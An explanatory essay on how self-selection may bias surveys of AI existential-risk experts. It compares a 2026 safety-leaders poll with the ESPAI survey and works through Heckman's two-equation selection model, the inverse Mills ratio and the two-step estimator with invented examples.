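# Correcting surveys of AI risk experts for self-selection with Heckman-type models

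## Why the average AI risk expert may not be representative

Surveys of AI risk experts ask people who know artificial intelligence well how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, usually meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Some respondents went to work on AI risk because they already thought the risk was high, so the average answer may not represent the views of experts in general. Economists have corrected for this kind of self-selection since the 1970s, and it seems natural to try their methods on surveys of AI risk experts.

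### Two surveys and the gap between them

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small gathering for leaders of the field that studies threats to humanity's survival, polled expected attendees on the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 respondents who agreed to publication, the median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Nine answered 70% or more, and the lowest answer was 5%.

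For AI researchers at large, 5% is a typical answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by the research group AI Impacts. The 2,778 respondents had published in 2022 in at least one of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). The survey randomly assigned each of them one of three questions about extinction.

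| Survey | Event in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 59 | 25% | 34% |
| ESPAI, October 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| ESPAI, October 2023 | The same outcome from human inability to control advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
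| ESPAI, October 2023 | The same outcome from future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Selection may not explain the whole gap. The leaders' question does not mention AI, so a nuclear war or a pandemic would count, and one respondent wrote that most of their probability came from knock-on effects of technology, such as nuclear war. Wording matters within ESPAI too. The question about extinction from losing control of AI drew a higher median than the question about extinction from AI in general, even though losing control is only one of several ways AI could cause extinction.

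The surveys are also 28 months apart, and opinion may have changed in that time. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In ESPAI 2023, about 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. The two questions also differ, so the comparison is only weak evidence that opinion has changed.

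Still, a gap in this direction is not new. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* reports that in a survey Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran between 2012 and 2014, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an existential catastrophe at around 20%, while people in ordinary technical research put it at around 7%.

The size of the gap depends on the scale. In percentage points, the step from 5% to 25% equals the step from 50% to 70%. In odds, the first step is a sixfold rise, from 1 to 19 up to 1 to 3, while the second only a little more than doubles the odds. Statisticians often work with the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), which maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line. The log-odds of 5% is about −2.9, that of 25% about −1.1, and that of 50% exactly 0. This scale suits a correction for selection because subtracting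 from the log-odds never produces a negative probability, whereas taking 20 percentage points off an answer of 5% does. However, an answer of exactly 0% has no finite log-odds. The mean of the log-odds, converted back to a percentage, also generally differs from the mean of the percentages, though the median is unaffected because the change of scale keeps the answers in the same order.

### Three filters

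Three selection steps determine whose views enter a published average of expert opinion. First, people decide whether to specialize in AI risk or AI safety (field entry). Second, someone chooses whom to invite to the survey. Third, some of those invited don't answer (usually called nonresponse).

Respondents to the leaders' survey passed through four stages of selection: they had made their names in the field, the organisers had picked them for the summit, they filled in the survey, and they consented to publication. The organisers acknowledged that the consent requirement was a further source of bias on top of attendance.

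In the comments under the results, readers questioned whether the respondents were representative. One argued that the organisers had chosen invitees partly for their agreement with one cluster of ideas, which the commenter guessed to be about 30% of the thinking on existential risk and AI safety. Another argued that people who think human-level AI is far away have less reason to join AI safety, and that people who worry about the harms of present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

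The first commenter also complained that attendees had received memos by prominent figures about what the field should prioritise, so the poll partly measured the memos' influence. The organisers granted that an event about existential risk selects for certain views, but they thought that many attendees had answered before reading much. The complaint about the memos concerns persuasion, which a correction for selection would not remove. Persuasion can have a large effect. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, polled a Harvard audience before and after an evening talk by Nate Soares, who leads a research institute that warns of extinction from AI. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%.

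Other surveys filter participants at different points. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, admitted only people with at least two years in a relevant role, such as a job at an AI laboratory or a safety organisation, or at least three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Many participants therefore qualified as experts partly by entering the field. They also rated most aspects of a risk only in areas where they said they had relevant knowledge, so self-selection also occurred on a smaller scale within the survey.

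ESPAI nearly eliminates selection by invitation, because AI Impacts wrote to every author whose address it could find, about 20,000 people. Selection by nonresponse remains, since 15% took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported some researchers' concern that the results leaned towards alarm. AI Impacts disputes this in its *FAQ*.

ESPAI's respondents also chose their careers, so the survey is not an unselected benchmark for the safety leaders. Kestin and Soares note that career selection could lower AI researchers' risk estimates, presumably because someone who expected the technology to end in disaster would be less keen to build it. If the average estimate is too low among ESPAI respondents and too high among safety leaders, relative to the population of interest, then the gap between the two surveys is larger than the bias in either one.

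### How selection bias arises

Selection bias is the difference between the average among the people observed and the average in the population of interest, caused by how people came to be observed. Wages are the textbook example. Suppose that five people could earn 10, 14, 18, 22 and 26 dollars an hour, and that each takes a job only if it pays more than 15. A survey of workers' wages would include only the last three, who earn 22 dollars on average. The average wage available to all five is 18 dollars, so the selection bias is 4 dollars. A larger survey would not reduce the bias, because the workers' average would still be 22 dollars with five million people in the same proportions.

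Beliefs can behave in the same way. In an invented population of 1,000 computer science graduates, 100 put the risk from AI at 40% and 900 put it at 5%, so the average is 8.5%. If one in ten of the worried graduates and one in a hundred of the rest go into AI safety, the field has 19 members, ten of them worried, and their average estimate is about 23%. The median rises from 5% among the graduates to 40% in the field. This happens without anyone exaggerating or changing their mind, and even if every member of the field answers the survey.

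The same 23% could also arise if AI safety recruited graduates without regard to their beliefs, and some were then convinced that the risk is high, by evidence or by the people around them. We cannot tell these two explanations apart from the average alone, and correlations between knowledge and concern do not help much. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew certain ideas from the safety literature. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that capable AI systems with very different final aims would still seek some of the same things along the way, including their own survival. Respondents who knew the term better were somewhat less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Field suggests that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity, which may be right, but people who already worry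 about AI also have more reason to read about instrumental convergence, and this would produce the same correlation. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in ESPAI, where participants who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher risk estimates, and either explanation could account for it.

### What reweighting can repair

Analysts usually correct an unrepresentative sample by reweighting, or counting the answers of under-represented groups more heavily. For example, women responded to ESPAI 2023 at about 66% of the overall rate, so an analyst might count each woman's answer about one and a half times.

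Reweighting by age, sex or country works only if, among people who are alike on those traits, those in the survey hold the same beliefs on average as those outside it. The invented graduates don't meet this condition. Even if the worried and unworried graduates are identical in age, sex and nationality, every set of weights on those traits still gives an average of 23%. The worried graduates are over-represented because they are worried, and no column in the data records that.

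The Harvard audience, who had given up an evening for a talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes close to being a real case. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from ESPAI, and the median answer before the talk was about 50%, against 5% among the AI authors. The 25 people from academia did not differ significantly from the 64 others on any measure, so weighting the audience to contain more academics would hardly have changed the result, although with only 25 academics the test could have missed a moderate difference. Kestin and Soares list other sources for part of the gap. Their question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, it had them choose a range instead of giving any number, and it came more than two years after ESPAI. To whatever extent self-selection also contributed, occupation did not capture it.

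Traits more closely related to beliefs about AI risk are more informative. Field acknowledged that experts interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer the survey, and split respondents by career to partly address this. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The safety group had at most about ten people, mostly from one fellowship programme, so its exact average is unreliable, but the difference is very large for a five-point scale.

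Splitting the results by career shows that the overall average depends on the mix of careers in the sample. It does not show what the academics who ignored the email believe, and about 90% of the people Field wrote to did not reply. Analysts also cannot weight by worry about extinction itself, because weighting by a trait requires knowing how common it is in the whole population, including among people who never answered. Official records and web pages can supply that information for sex or country, but not for how much AI researchers worried about extinction when they chose their careers.

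### Heckman's idea, and the state of its use

The economist James Heckman proposed modelling the quantity of interest together with what brings a person into the sample. If the unrecorded causes of the two are correlated, the model estimates that correlation and uses it to estimate what the average would have been with everyone in the sample.

Heckman-type models are appealing for AI risk surveys because they allow people with similar recorded characteristics to differ in their beliefs. But they require strong assumptions about the people who did not respond.

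No one appears to have published a correction of this type for a survey of AI risk opinion. Survey teams have focused on nonresponse. For ESPAI, AI Impacts kept the invitation vague about the topic, paid participants, and looked up demographic details for many nonrespondents. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that most groups responded to the survey at similar rates.

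An exchange in the comments on *2022 ai expert survey results* is a fair example of how survey researchers handle selection bias. A member of the 2022 ESPAI team wrote that they had no data on selection bias and could think of no good way to measure it, and later explained that they meant bias from the invitation's logos and wording. Another commenter suggested collecting demographic variables on non-respondents, checking whether those variables predicted participation, and then checking whether they correlated with particular answers. Baobao Zhang and Noemi Dreksler had done some of this for a 2019 survey of machine learning researchers.

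That is a sensible check on nonresponse, subject to the same condition as reweighting. It doesn't correct for who enters the field, because everyone on the invitation list has already chosen a career. Using Heckman's method on AI risk surveys is therefore still a proposal, and evidence on how well it might work has to come from research on other topics.

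## Deciding what an unselected expert opinion would be

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns that experts who volunteer for AI risk surveys may be more concerned than "the broader expert population". That is plausible, but it doesn't specify who belongs to the broader population, or whether its members should give their current views or the views they would hold after studying the subject. These choices lead to different estimates and require different data, so an analyst has to make them before fitting a model.

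### Beliefs with and without specialist work

Let Y0 be the risk estimate a person would give without having done specialist work on AI risk, and Y1 the estimate the same person would give after doing it. A survey can record only Y1 for specialists and only Y0 for everyone else. Y1 − Y0 is the effect of the work on the person's estimate. This effect could come from evidence, from colleagues' opinions, or from having a career that depends on the risk being real.

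An "unselected expert opinion" might then mean the population average of Y0, which is what people would say if none of them had specialised, or of Y1, which is what they would say if all of them had. Someone who mainly distrusts the field's culture might instead want the average estimate specialists held before they entered the field. That average leaves out the influence of the work, but it still covers only people the field attracted.

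The choice between the two population averages depends on how specialist work changes people's opinions. If it mostly teaches them about AI risk, the average of Y1 is the better guide, because someone who has never thought about the subject has little expertise in it. If it mostly makes them conform, the average of Y0 is less distorted. The term "expert opinion" fits Y1 better, since the work is supposed to supply the expertise.

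### Splitting the gap between specialists and others

Write E[ ] for an average, and let D be 1 for people who entered the field and 0 for people who did not. Comparing a survey of specialists with a survey of outsiders gives the gap

E[Y1 | D=1] − E[Y0 | D=0],

where the vertical bar means "among". Subtracting and then adding the specialists' average before entry, E[Y0 | D=1], leaves the total unchanged and splits it in two:

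gap = (E[Y1 | D=1] − E[Y0 | D=1]) + (E[Y0 | D=1] − E[Y0 | D=0]).

The left bracket is the average effect of specialist work on the people who did it. The right bracket is prior selection, the difference in belief that existed before anyone specialised.

In the earlier example of 1,000 invented graduates, 100 put the risk at 40% and 900 put it at 5%. Ten of the first group and nine of the second go into AI safety. We now assume that specialist work would add 0.7 to anyone's log-odds, which roughly doubles the odds.

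| Average | Log-odds | Converted to a probability |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 without specialist work (population average of Y0) | −2.69 | 6.4% |
| All 1,000 after specialist work (population average of Y1) | −1.99 | 12.0% |
| The 19 specialists before they entered | −1.61 | 16.7% |
| The 19 specialists now | −0.91 | 28.7% |
| The 981 others now | −2.71 | 6.2% |

The first figure is 6.4% because it averages log-odds, which gives more weight to the low answers; averaging the percentages would give 8.5%. The gap between the specialists and the others is 1.80 in log-odds, of which specialist work accounts for 0.70 and prior selection for 1.10. The specialists' odds are therefore about six times the others', with a factor of two from the work and a factor of three from selection.

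Surveys of specialists almost never record their average opinion before they entered the field. Kestin and Soares did record opinions beforehand, but for the audience of one evening's talk rather than a profession. The median was 50% before the talk, 70% after it and 5% among AI authors, or 0, 0.85 and −2.94 in log-odds. The change over the evening makes up 0.85 of the 3.79 gap between the audience after the talk and the AI authors, or 22%. The other 2.94 mixes prior selection with the other differences between the two surveys. The split is also rough because the median could only move by a whole answer band. Using the means instead (50.5% before, 56.9% after, 16.2% among AI authors) reduces the evening's share to 13%.

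After the talk, estimates rose by an average of 12 percentage points among people who had heard only a little about the topic and fell by 4 among self-described experts, although only two of the ten experts changed their answer. Field randomly assigned AI experts one of four short readings, including a magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction, and their views barely changed whichever they read. But attending a talk or reading a few pages is very different from working in a field for years, so the effect of specialist work on specialists' views remains unknown.

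### Two fields that have tried to separate the parts

Economists have similarly asked whether studying economics makes people selfish or whether selfish people choose to study it. *Political Economists Are Neither Selfish Nor Indoctrinated* (Frey and Meier, 2001) used records of 28,586 students at the University of Zurich over five semesters. Each semester, every student had to decide whether to give a few francs to two funds, one for needy students and one for foreign students. Among economics students, 61.8% gave to at least one fund, compared with 68.7% of other students, and the difference existed before the economics students had attended any lectures.

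The study also shows how selection can look like learning in a simple comparison. Economics students in the later stage of their degree looked less generous than those in the earlier stage, by 6.7 percentage points after subtracting any such difference among other students. But many students fail the exam between the stages, so those who remain may differ from those who started. When Frey and Meier followed the same individuals over time, they found no sign that economics teaching had reduced giving. Comparing senior AI safety researchers with new recruits has the same weakness, because people who conclude that the risk is small may leave the field.

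*Selection or indoctrination* (Bauman and Rose, 2011) used donation records from the University of Washington to study a similar question. It found a selection effect among economics majors, and found that training reduced giving among students who took economics courses without majoring in it. So training can have different effects on people who choose a field and people who don't. In the graduates example, specialist work moved everyone by the same 0.7. If the real average effect differs between specialists and other people, adding the effect on specialists to the population average of Y0 will not give the population average of Y1.

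Working in a field can also shift beliefs in the opposite direction to selection. In a large survey of philosophers, about 70% of those specialising in religion accepted or leaned towards theism, compared with 16% of all respondents. De Cruz (2018), in *Religious beliefs and philosophical views*, asked philosophers of religion whether their beliefs had changed. Seventeen (12.2%) had moved from religious belief to non-belief and 13 (9.4%) had moved the other way, according to figures quoted by Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?* These numbers are no evidence that the field's theism came from conversion, and at most weak evidence that philosophy undermines faith. Many of the losses happened in undergraduate years and, as Rasmussen points out, most respondents were theists, so more people had faith to lose.

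De Cruz relied on people's accounts of their own past, and she warned that respondents may not notice what influenced them or may want to seem more rational than they were. Asking AI safety researchers what they believed before they joined the field would have the same problem. It would be better to ask people before they join, for example when they apply for a first fellowship, and again some years later.

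### What a correction fitted to specialists recovers

A Heckman-type correction applied to a survey of specialists uses their present answers, which are all values of Y1. If it works, it estimates what the average of Y1 would be if the whole population had specialised. Kline and Walters (2017), in *On Heckits, LATE, and Numerical Equivalence*, distinguish this "one-sided" problem, in which the data include outcomes only for people who entered, from a "two-sided" one with outcomes for both groups. The two-sided version fits a separate outcome equation to each group, so it can estimate the population averages of both Y1 and Y0. The difference between these averages is the average effect of specialist work.

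Agreement with a survey of outsiders, such as ESPAI's median of 5%, would not show that a correction to safety researchers' answers had worked. The two figures should agree only if specialist work has no average effect on beliefs, and whether it has one is part of the dispute. Among the graduates, a perfect correction lowers the 19 specialists' figure from 28.7% to 12.0%, while a survey of the 981 others gives 6.2%. A method that lowered the specialists' figure to 6.2% would have removed the effect of the work along with the selection.

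Someone who wants the population average of Y0 may not need to correct the specialists' answers. In the example, the 981 outsiders average 6.2% and the whole population averages 6.4%. The two are close because the field is so small. It is better to estimate this average by surveying the general population and accounting for nonresponse. The Heckman approach to field entry makes most sense for someone who wants the average of Y1, which a survey of outsiders can't measure.

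### Choosing the target population

The averages also depend on who is in the population. All authors at leading AI venues are the easiest population to use, because conference programmes list them and ESPAI has already surveyed them. But some of the specialists whose answers need correcting, such as policy researchers and heads of safety organisations, may never have published at such a venue, so they would fall outside the population. Engineers who publish nothing and people who left AI because it frightened them would also fall outside it.

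The group of all people with the skills to do AI safety work is closer to what people seem to mean by comparable, unselected experts. It could include mathematicians, security engineers and perhaps lawyers. It excludes AI researchers whose skills would be of little use in safety work, if there are any. However, nobody has a list of its members, and two analysts could draw its boundary quite differently. It also contains many people who would never take such a job, and for them Y1 is highly hypothetical. The data contain almost no information about what a committed sceptic would say after five years at a safety organisation, so the answer has to come from the model's assumptions.

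The records are best for people who seriously considered the field, such as applicants to safety fellowships, because programmes know whom they accepted and turned down. But this population leaves out people who thought the risk too small to bother applying. Suppose that 50 of the worried graduates and 45 of the others considered AI safety, and one in five of each group went into it, giving the same ten worried and nine unworried specialists as before. The specialists are exactly representative of the 95 people who considered the field, so a correct analysis would find no selection bias. All of the selection happened earlier, when people decided whether to consider the field.

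A study of applicants could still be worth doing, since it might show whether admission favours people who are worried about AI risk, but its result should not be called "unselected expert opinion". That phrase should in principle refer to the opinion of everyone with the relevant skills, though in practice an analyst might settle for people who have published AI research and say who that leaves out.

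### Records of people who stayed out

Whichever population the analyst chooses, the selection equation has to predict who enters the field, which requires data on both people who entered and people who didn't. Suppose a survey of safety researchers finds that 60% went to a university with an AI safety group. If 60% of comparable people who stayed out also did, the groups made no visible difference to entry, but if only 10% did, the groups may have mattered a lot.

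Data on entrants alone can't show what draws people into AI safety research. In the standard method for fitting the entry equation, which Kline and Walters set out, each entrant adds log P to a total, where P is the model's probability that a person with those traits enters, and each non-entrant adds log(1 − P). The fitted model is the one with the highest total. With no non-entrants in the data, the total is highest when P equals 1 for everybody, so the model predicts that everyone becomes an AI safety researcher, whatever their traits.

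The 2026 survey of safety leaders has this problem because it had no list of people who might have become safety leaders but did something else. Surveying more safety leaders would not help.

A one-sided correction needs only the non-entrants' traits and the fact that they did not enter, not their risk estimates. For some populations, an analyst could assemble this information from public sources. For example, they could mark which people on the ESPAI invitation list work on safety, although deciding who counts would take some judgement. Totals can also stand in for individual records. If we know how many people in the population have a trait and how many of the specialists have it, we can divide the second number by the first to get the rate of entry among people with that trait.

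Truncated regression is a method for data with no records on the people left out. It assumes that a known cutoff in the outcome determines who appears in the data, and it infers the missing part of the distribution from the shape of the rest. It would suit a field that admitted everyone who put the risk above 20% and nobody else. AI safety does not select people this way, and the lowest estimate among the 59 leaders was 5%.

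### The comparison group is selected too

People often compare AI risk specialists with superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments and usually no professional stake in AI. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), superforecasters and domain experts differ by roughly a factor of ten on existential risk from AI. Hand-picked groups can differ much more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project with 11 "concerned" and 11 "skeptical" participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. But the institute recruited these people because they disagreed, so the gap between them is weak evidence of how experts and forecasters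 differ in general.

The general pattern may exist because the experts are the selected group. People who worry about AI risk have more reason to work on it. In the institute's larger 2022 tournament, 42% of the domain experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI risk as a priority, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

The reply is that the same process also changes the comparison group. Talented forecasters who become alarmed about AI may go to work on AI safety, which leaves those who remain in general forecasting less alarmed on average. On this view, the forecasters' average is too low, and treating it as neutral makes the specialists look more biased than they are.

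Both effects are probably real, but they may differ in size. Among the invented graduates, losing ten worried people to AI safety lowers the average of those who remain from 6.4% to 6.2%. If every worried graduate left, the average would fall to 5%. Departures can change a comparison group's average a lot only if worried people made up a large part of the group. That possibility is hard to rule out for superforecasters, a small group whose members needed time to build a record, but departures alone seem unlikely to produce a tenfold gap.

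Superforecasters are not always less worried than experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel survey from May and June 2026 about a disaster much smaller than extinction, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster put the probability at 70% and the median expert at 62%. The Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Those questions were about the near future, so the results are weak evidence about who forecasts extinction better, but they give no reason to use the superforecasters' average as the unselected benchmark.

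### Arguments are selected too

If a lottery assigned people to AI safety careers, worried people would be no more likely to enter the field than anyone else, so the specialists' average opinion would have no selection bias from field entry. But the arguments they met at work might still be one-sided. People who find the case for AI risk convincing may spend years refining it and answering objections, while those who find it unconvincing tend to work on something else and never develop their objections beyond a first reaction. A newcomer who weighed both sides' arguments fairly could end up more worried than the evidence warrants.

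The available arguments help to determine Y1 itself, which limits what a statistical correction can show. Even a perfect estimate of the population average of Y1 describes what people would believe after meeting the arguments that the field happens to have produced. To find out what they would believe if both sides were equally well argued, someone would have to develop the less developed sceptical case, perhaps by paying able sceptics to work on it for several years. A lopsided literature may still reach the right conclusion, as it does on evolution, which biologists have defended in far more writing than critics have produced against it.

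Using language models instead of experts may not avoid both kinds of selection. Models don't choose careers, but they learn from what people have written, and people who take AI risk seriously have probably written a disproportionate share of the detailed discussion of it. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* put ESPAI's extinction question to 241 models and got a median answer of 10%, with nine in ten of the models' estimates between 3.5% and 15.8%. These estimates vary far less than those of human experts, but overlapping training text could produce that agreement whether or not 10% is a good estimate.

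## The two-equation model and its correction term

After choosing a target population, the analyst tries to estimate its average Y1, the risk estimate a person would give after specialist work. Heckman's model does this with an outcome equation for the risk estimate and a selection equation for field entry.

### The two equations

For each person in the target population, the equations are

outcome equation: Y1 = xβ + ε

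selection equation: S = zγ + u, where D = 1 if S > 0 and D = 0 otherwise.

| Symbol | Meaning | What the analyst knows |
|---|---|---|
| Y1 | Risk estimate after specialist work, in log-odds | The entrants' values only |
| x | Recorded traits that may affect the estimate, such as age and discipline, plus a constant | Everyone's values |
| β | The weight of each trait in x | Unknown |
| ε | All other influences on the estimate | Unknown |
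| S | Propensity to enter the field | Only whether it is above zero |
| z | Recorded traits that may affect entry, plus a constant | Everyone's values |
| γ | The weight of each trait in z | Unknown |
| u | All other influences on entry | Unknown |
| D | 1 for people who entered, 0 for everyone else | Everyone's values |

The term xβ is a weighted sum of a person's traits and gives the average estimate among people with those traits. Similarly, zγ gives the average propensity to enter among people with the traits in z. In the simplest case, x and z contain only the constant, so xβ is the population mean and zγ is the same for everybody.

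*The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background document for Heckman's Nobel prize, uses the same two equations to describe a person's market wage and propensity to work.

Heckman's model assumes that ε and u have a joint normal distribution. Each is then bell-shaped around zero, and the average of ε changes linearly with u. The standard deviation of ε is σ, measured in log-odds. The standard deviation of u is 1 by convention. We never observe S, and multiplying every S by ten would leave everyone in the same career, so we cannot estimate its scale from the data. Ding (2014), in *Bayesian Robust Inference of Sample Selection Using Selection-t Models*, fixes the standard deviation of u at 1 for this reason. The threshold of zero is also arbitrary, because a different threshold would only change the coefficient on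 the constant in z.

The remaining quantity is ρ, the selection correlation between ε and u. It is positive if people with unrecorded reasons to enter the field also tend to have unrecorded reasons for a high risk estimate. For example, an anxious temperament or an early liking for a certain kind of science fiction might make someone more likely both to enter the field and to give a high estimate. But ρ could also be negative, because people who think disaster is almost certain may see no point in working to prevent it, and the field may appeal more to those who think the problem is solvable.

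### Deriving the correction

We want to know how the entrants' average differs from the average of everyone with the same traits. Taking the average of the outcome equation among entrants gives

E[Y1 | D=1] = xβ + E[ε | D=1].

The first term is the population average for people with traits x, and the second is the selection bias. A person enters the sample when zγ + u > 0, or equivalently when u > −zγ, so the bias equals E[ε | u > −zγ].

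Joint normality makes this easier to work out, because it lets us split ε into a part that moves with u and a part v that is independent of u:

ε = ρσu + v.

The multiplier is ρσ because a rise of one standard deviation in u goes with an average rise of ρ standard deviations in ε, and each of those is worth σ. Selecting people on u does nothing to the average of v, which stays at zero. Therefore

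E[ε | u > −zγ] = ρσ × E[u | u > −zγ].

What remains is the average of a standard normal variable above a cutoff. To find it, we add up every value of u above −zγ, weighted by the height of the bell curve φ(u), and divide by the share of people above the cutoff. The sum is the integral of uφ(u). Since uφ(u) is the derivative of −φ(u), the integral from −zγ upwards is φ(−zγ), which equals φ(zγ) because the curve is symmetric. The share above the cutoff is Φ(zγ), where Φ is the area under the bell curve to the left of a point. The average is therefore

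λ = φ(zγ) / Φ(zγ).

This is the inverse Mills ratio, whose name comes from John P. Mills, who published a table of its reciprocal in 1926. Putting the pieces together gives the main result:

E[Y1 | D=1] = xβ + ρσλ.

Here λ is the average unobserved push towards entry among the people who entered, in standard deviations. Multiplying by ρ gives the part of that push that carries over to beliefs, and multiplying by σ converts it into log-odds. Since σ and λ are always positive, the sign of ρ determines whether specialists' answers are too high or too low. If ρ is zero, there is no selection bias, however few people enter. The bias is also small when nearly everyone enters, even if the correlation is strong, because λ is then close to zero.

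### An invented example

Suppose the mean of Y1 in the population is −3 in log-odds, which converts to 4.7%. Let σ be 1.5 and ρ be 0.6, and suppose 5% of people enter the field, with no recorded traits to distinguish them. The point with 5% of the bell curve to its left is −1.645. The curve's height there is 0.103, and dividing by 0.05 gives a λ of about 2.06. The selection bias is then

0.6 × 1.5 × 2.06 ≈ 1.86,

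and the entrants' mean is −3 + 1.86, or about −1.14. This converts to 24%. The other 95% of the population would average −3.10 (4.3%) if they did specialist work.

Holding the other numbers fixed, the bias grows as entry becomes rarer:

| Share who enter | λ | Selection bias in log-odds | Entrants' mean, converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 5.6% |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.72 | 9.3% |
| 20% | 1.40 | 1.26 | 15% |
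| 5% | 2.06 | 1.86 | 24% |
| 1% | 2.67 | 2.40 | 35% |

These illustrative numbers show that a moderately strong correlation can produce a gap about as large as the one between ESPAI and the safety leaders, but they are not evidence that selection explains that gap or any other. No one has measured ρ for AI risk specialists.

The converted figures also differ from the mean percentages. In the example, the population's mean percentage is about 9.7%, twice the converted 4.7%, and the entrants' is about 29% instead of 24%. To get the mean percentage, an analyst has to convert the whole estimated distribution and then take the average. The 4.7% is still the population median, since a normal distribution has the same mean and median.

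### Heckman's two-step estimator

In real data, the analyst doesn't know ρ and σ. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper that became a 1979 article in *Econometrica*, found a simple way to estimate their product. A regression of the entrants' answers on x is biased because it leaves out a variable, λ. If the analyst can calculate λ for each entrant and add it to the regression, this removes the bias.

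The first step is a probit, a regression for yes-or-no outcomes in which the probability of a yes is Φ(zγ). The analyst fits it to everyone in the data, including non-entrants, to find the weights γ that best predict who entered. The analyst then uses these weights to calculate zγ for each entrant, and uses zγ to calculate λ. The less likely a person's recorded traits made them to enter, the larger their λ, since they probably had strong unrecorded reasons for entering.

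The second step is an ordinary regression of the entrants' log-odds on x and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρσ, and the other coefficients estimate β. The analyst then estimates the population average by averaging xβ, without the λ term, over everyone in the target population, including the people who stayed out.

*Is the Magic Still There?*, a review of the method's use in criminology, lists calculating λ among the common problems. Some authors write λ as φ/Φ and others as φ/(1 − Φ), with the opposite sign on the argument. Both versions are correct, but using one formula with the other's sign gives the wrong λ. In the invented example, this mistake produces a λ of 0.11 instead of 2.06, and the correction nearly disappears.

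Stata's *heckman*, the manual page for a widely used statistics program, includes an example with fictional data on 2,000 women, of whom 1,343 work. The outcome equation predicts wages from education and age. The selection equation adds marriage and the number of children. Working women earn 23.69 an hour on average. The two-step method gives a coefficient of 4.00 on λ and an estimated ρ of 0.67. Putting the average education and age of all 2,000 women into the corrected wage equation gives about 21.26, so the average wage on offer is roughly a tenth lower than the average wage among workers. Part of that reduction reflects recorded differences in age and education, and part comes from λ. (The program prints ρσ under the label "lambda", which can confuse people who use λ for the ratio itself.)

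Heckman applied the method to 1,735 married women aged 30 to 44, 812 of whom had worked in 1966. The correction made little difference to the wage equation but a large difference to the equation for annual hours of work. An additional child under six was associated with 141 fewer hours a year without λ and 925 fewer with it. Heckman's explanation was that mothers of young children who still have jobs are unusually keen to work, which hides much of the effect a child has on any one woman's hours.

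That explanation makes sense, but the result depended on how Heckman treated work experience in the model. Experience reflects past decisions to work, so it may share unrecorded causes with the present decision. When he entered experience as recorded, the coefficient on λ was −202 and statistically indistinguishable from zero. When he replaced it with a prediction from other variables, the coefficient became +2,401. He had reasons to prefer the second version, including a statistical test, but this one choice changed the apparent selection bias from little or none to very large. Analysts of a survey of AI researchers would face similar choices. For instance, past attendance at an AI safety reading group predicts entry into the field, but it also reflects how worried the person already was.

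The λ term also affects comparisons between specialists. Suppose ρ is positive and some trait raises both the likelihood of entering the field and risk estimates. Specialists with the trait needed less of a push from unrecorded factors to enter, so their λ is smaller and their answers are less inflated. The uncorrected regression then understates the trait's effect, as the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains for education and wages. Patterns among AI safety researchers may therefore differ from those in the wider population even if the survey reaches every researcher.

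### Why ordinary standard errors are wrong

The second-step regression prints standard errors, but they are generally wrong, for two reasons.

First, the usual formula assumes that answers scatter equally around the regression line for everyone. Selection breaks this assumption when the chance of entry varies between people, because it removes some of the variation in ε, and removes more where fewer people enter. In the invented example, where 5% enter, the standard deviation of ε is 1.5 in the population but 1.25 among the entrants. If 90% entered, it would be 1.42 among the entrants.

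Second, the regression treats λ as known, although it comes from an estimated probit. Every entrant's λ depends on the same estimates of γ, so errors in those estimates make the λ values wrong in related ways, and these errors do not cancel out as independent errors would. The ordinary formula leaves out this uncertainty, so it can make the correction look more precise than it is.

Heckman derived a formula that deals with both problems, and statistical software now applies it automatically. An alternative is the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the data, with replacement, and repeats both the probit and the regression on each one. The spread of the resulting estimates measures the uncertainty. Repeating only the regression would leave out the second problem.

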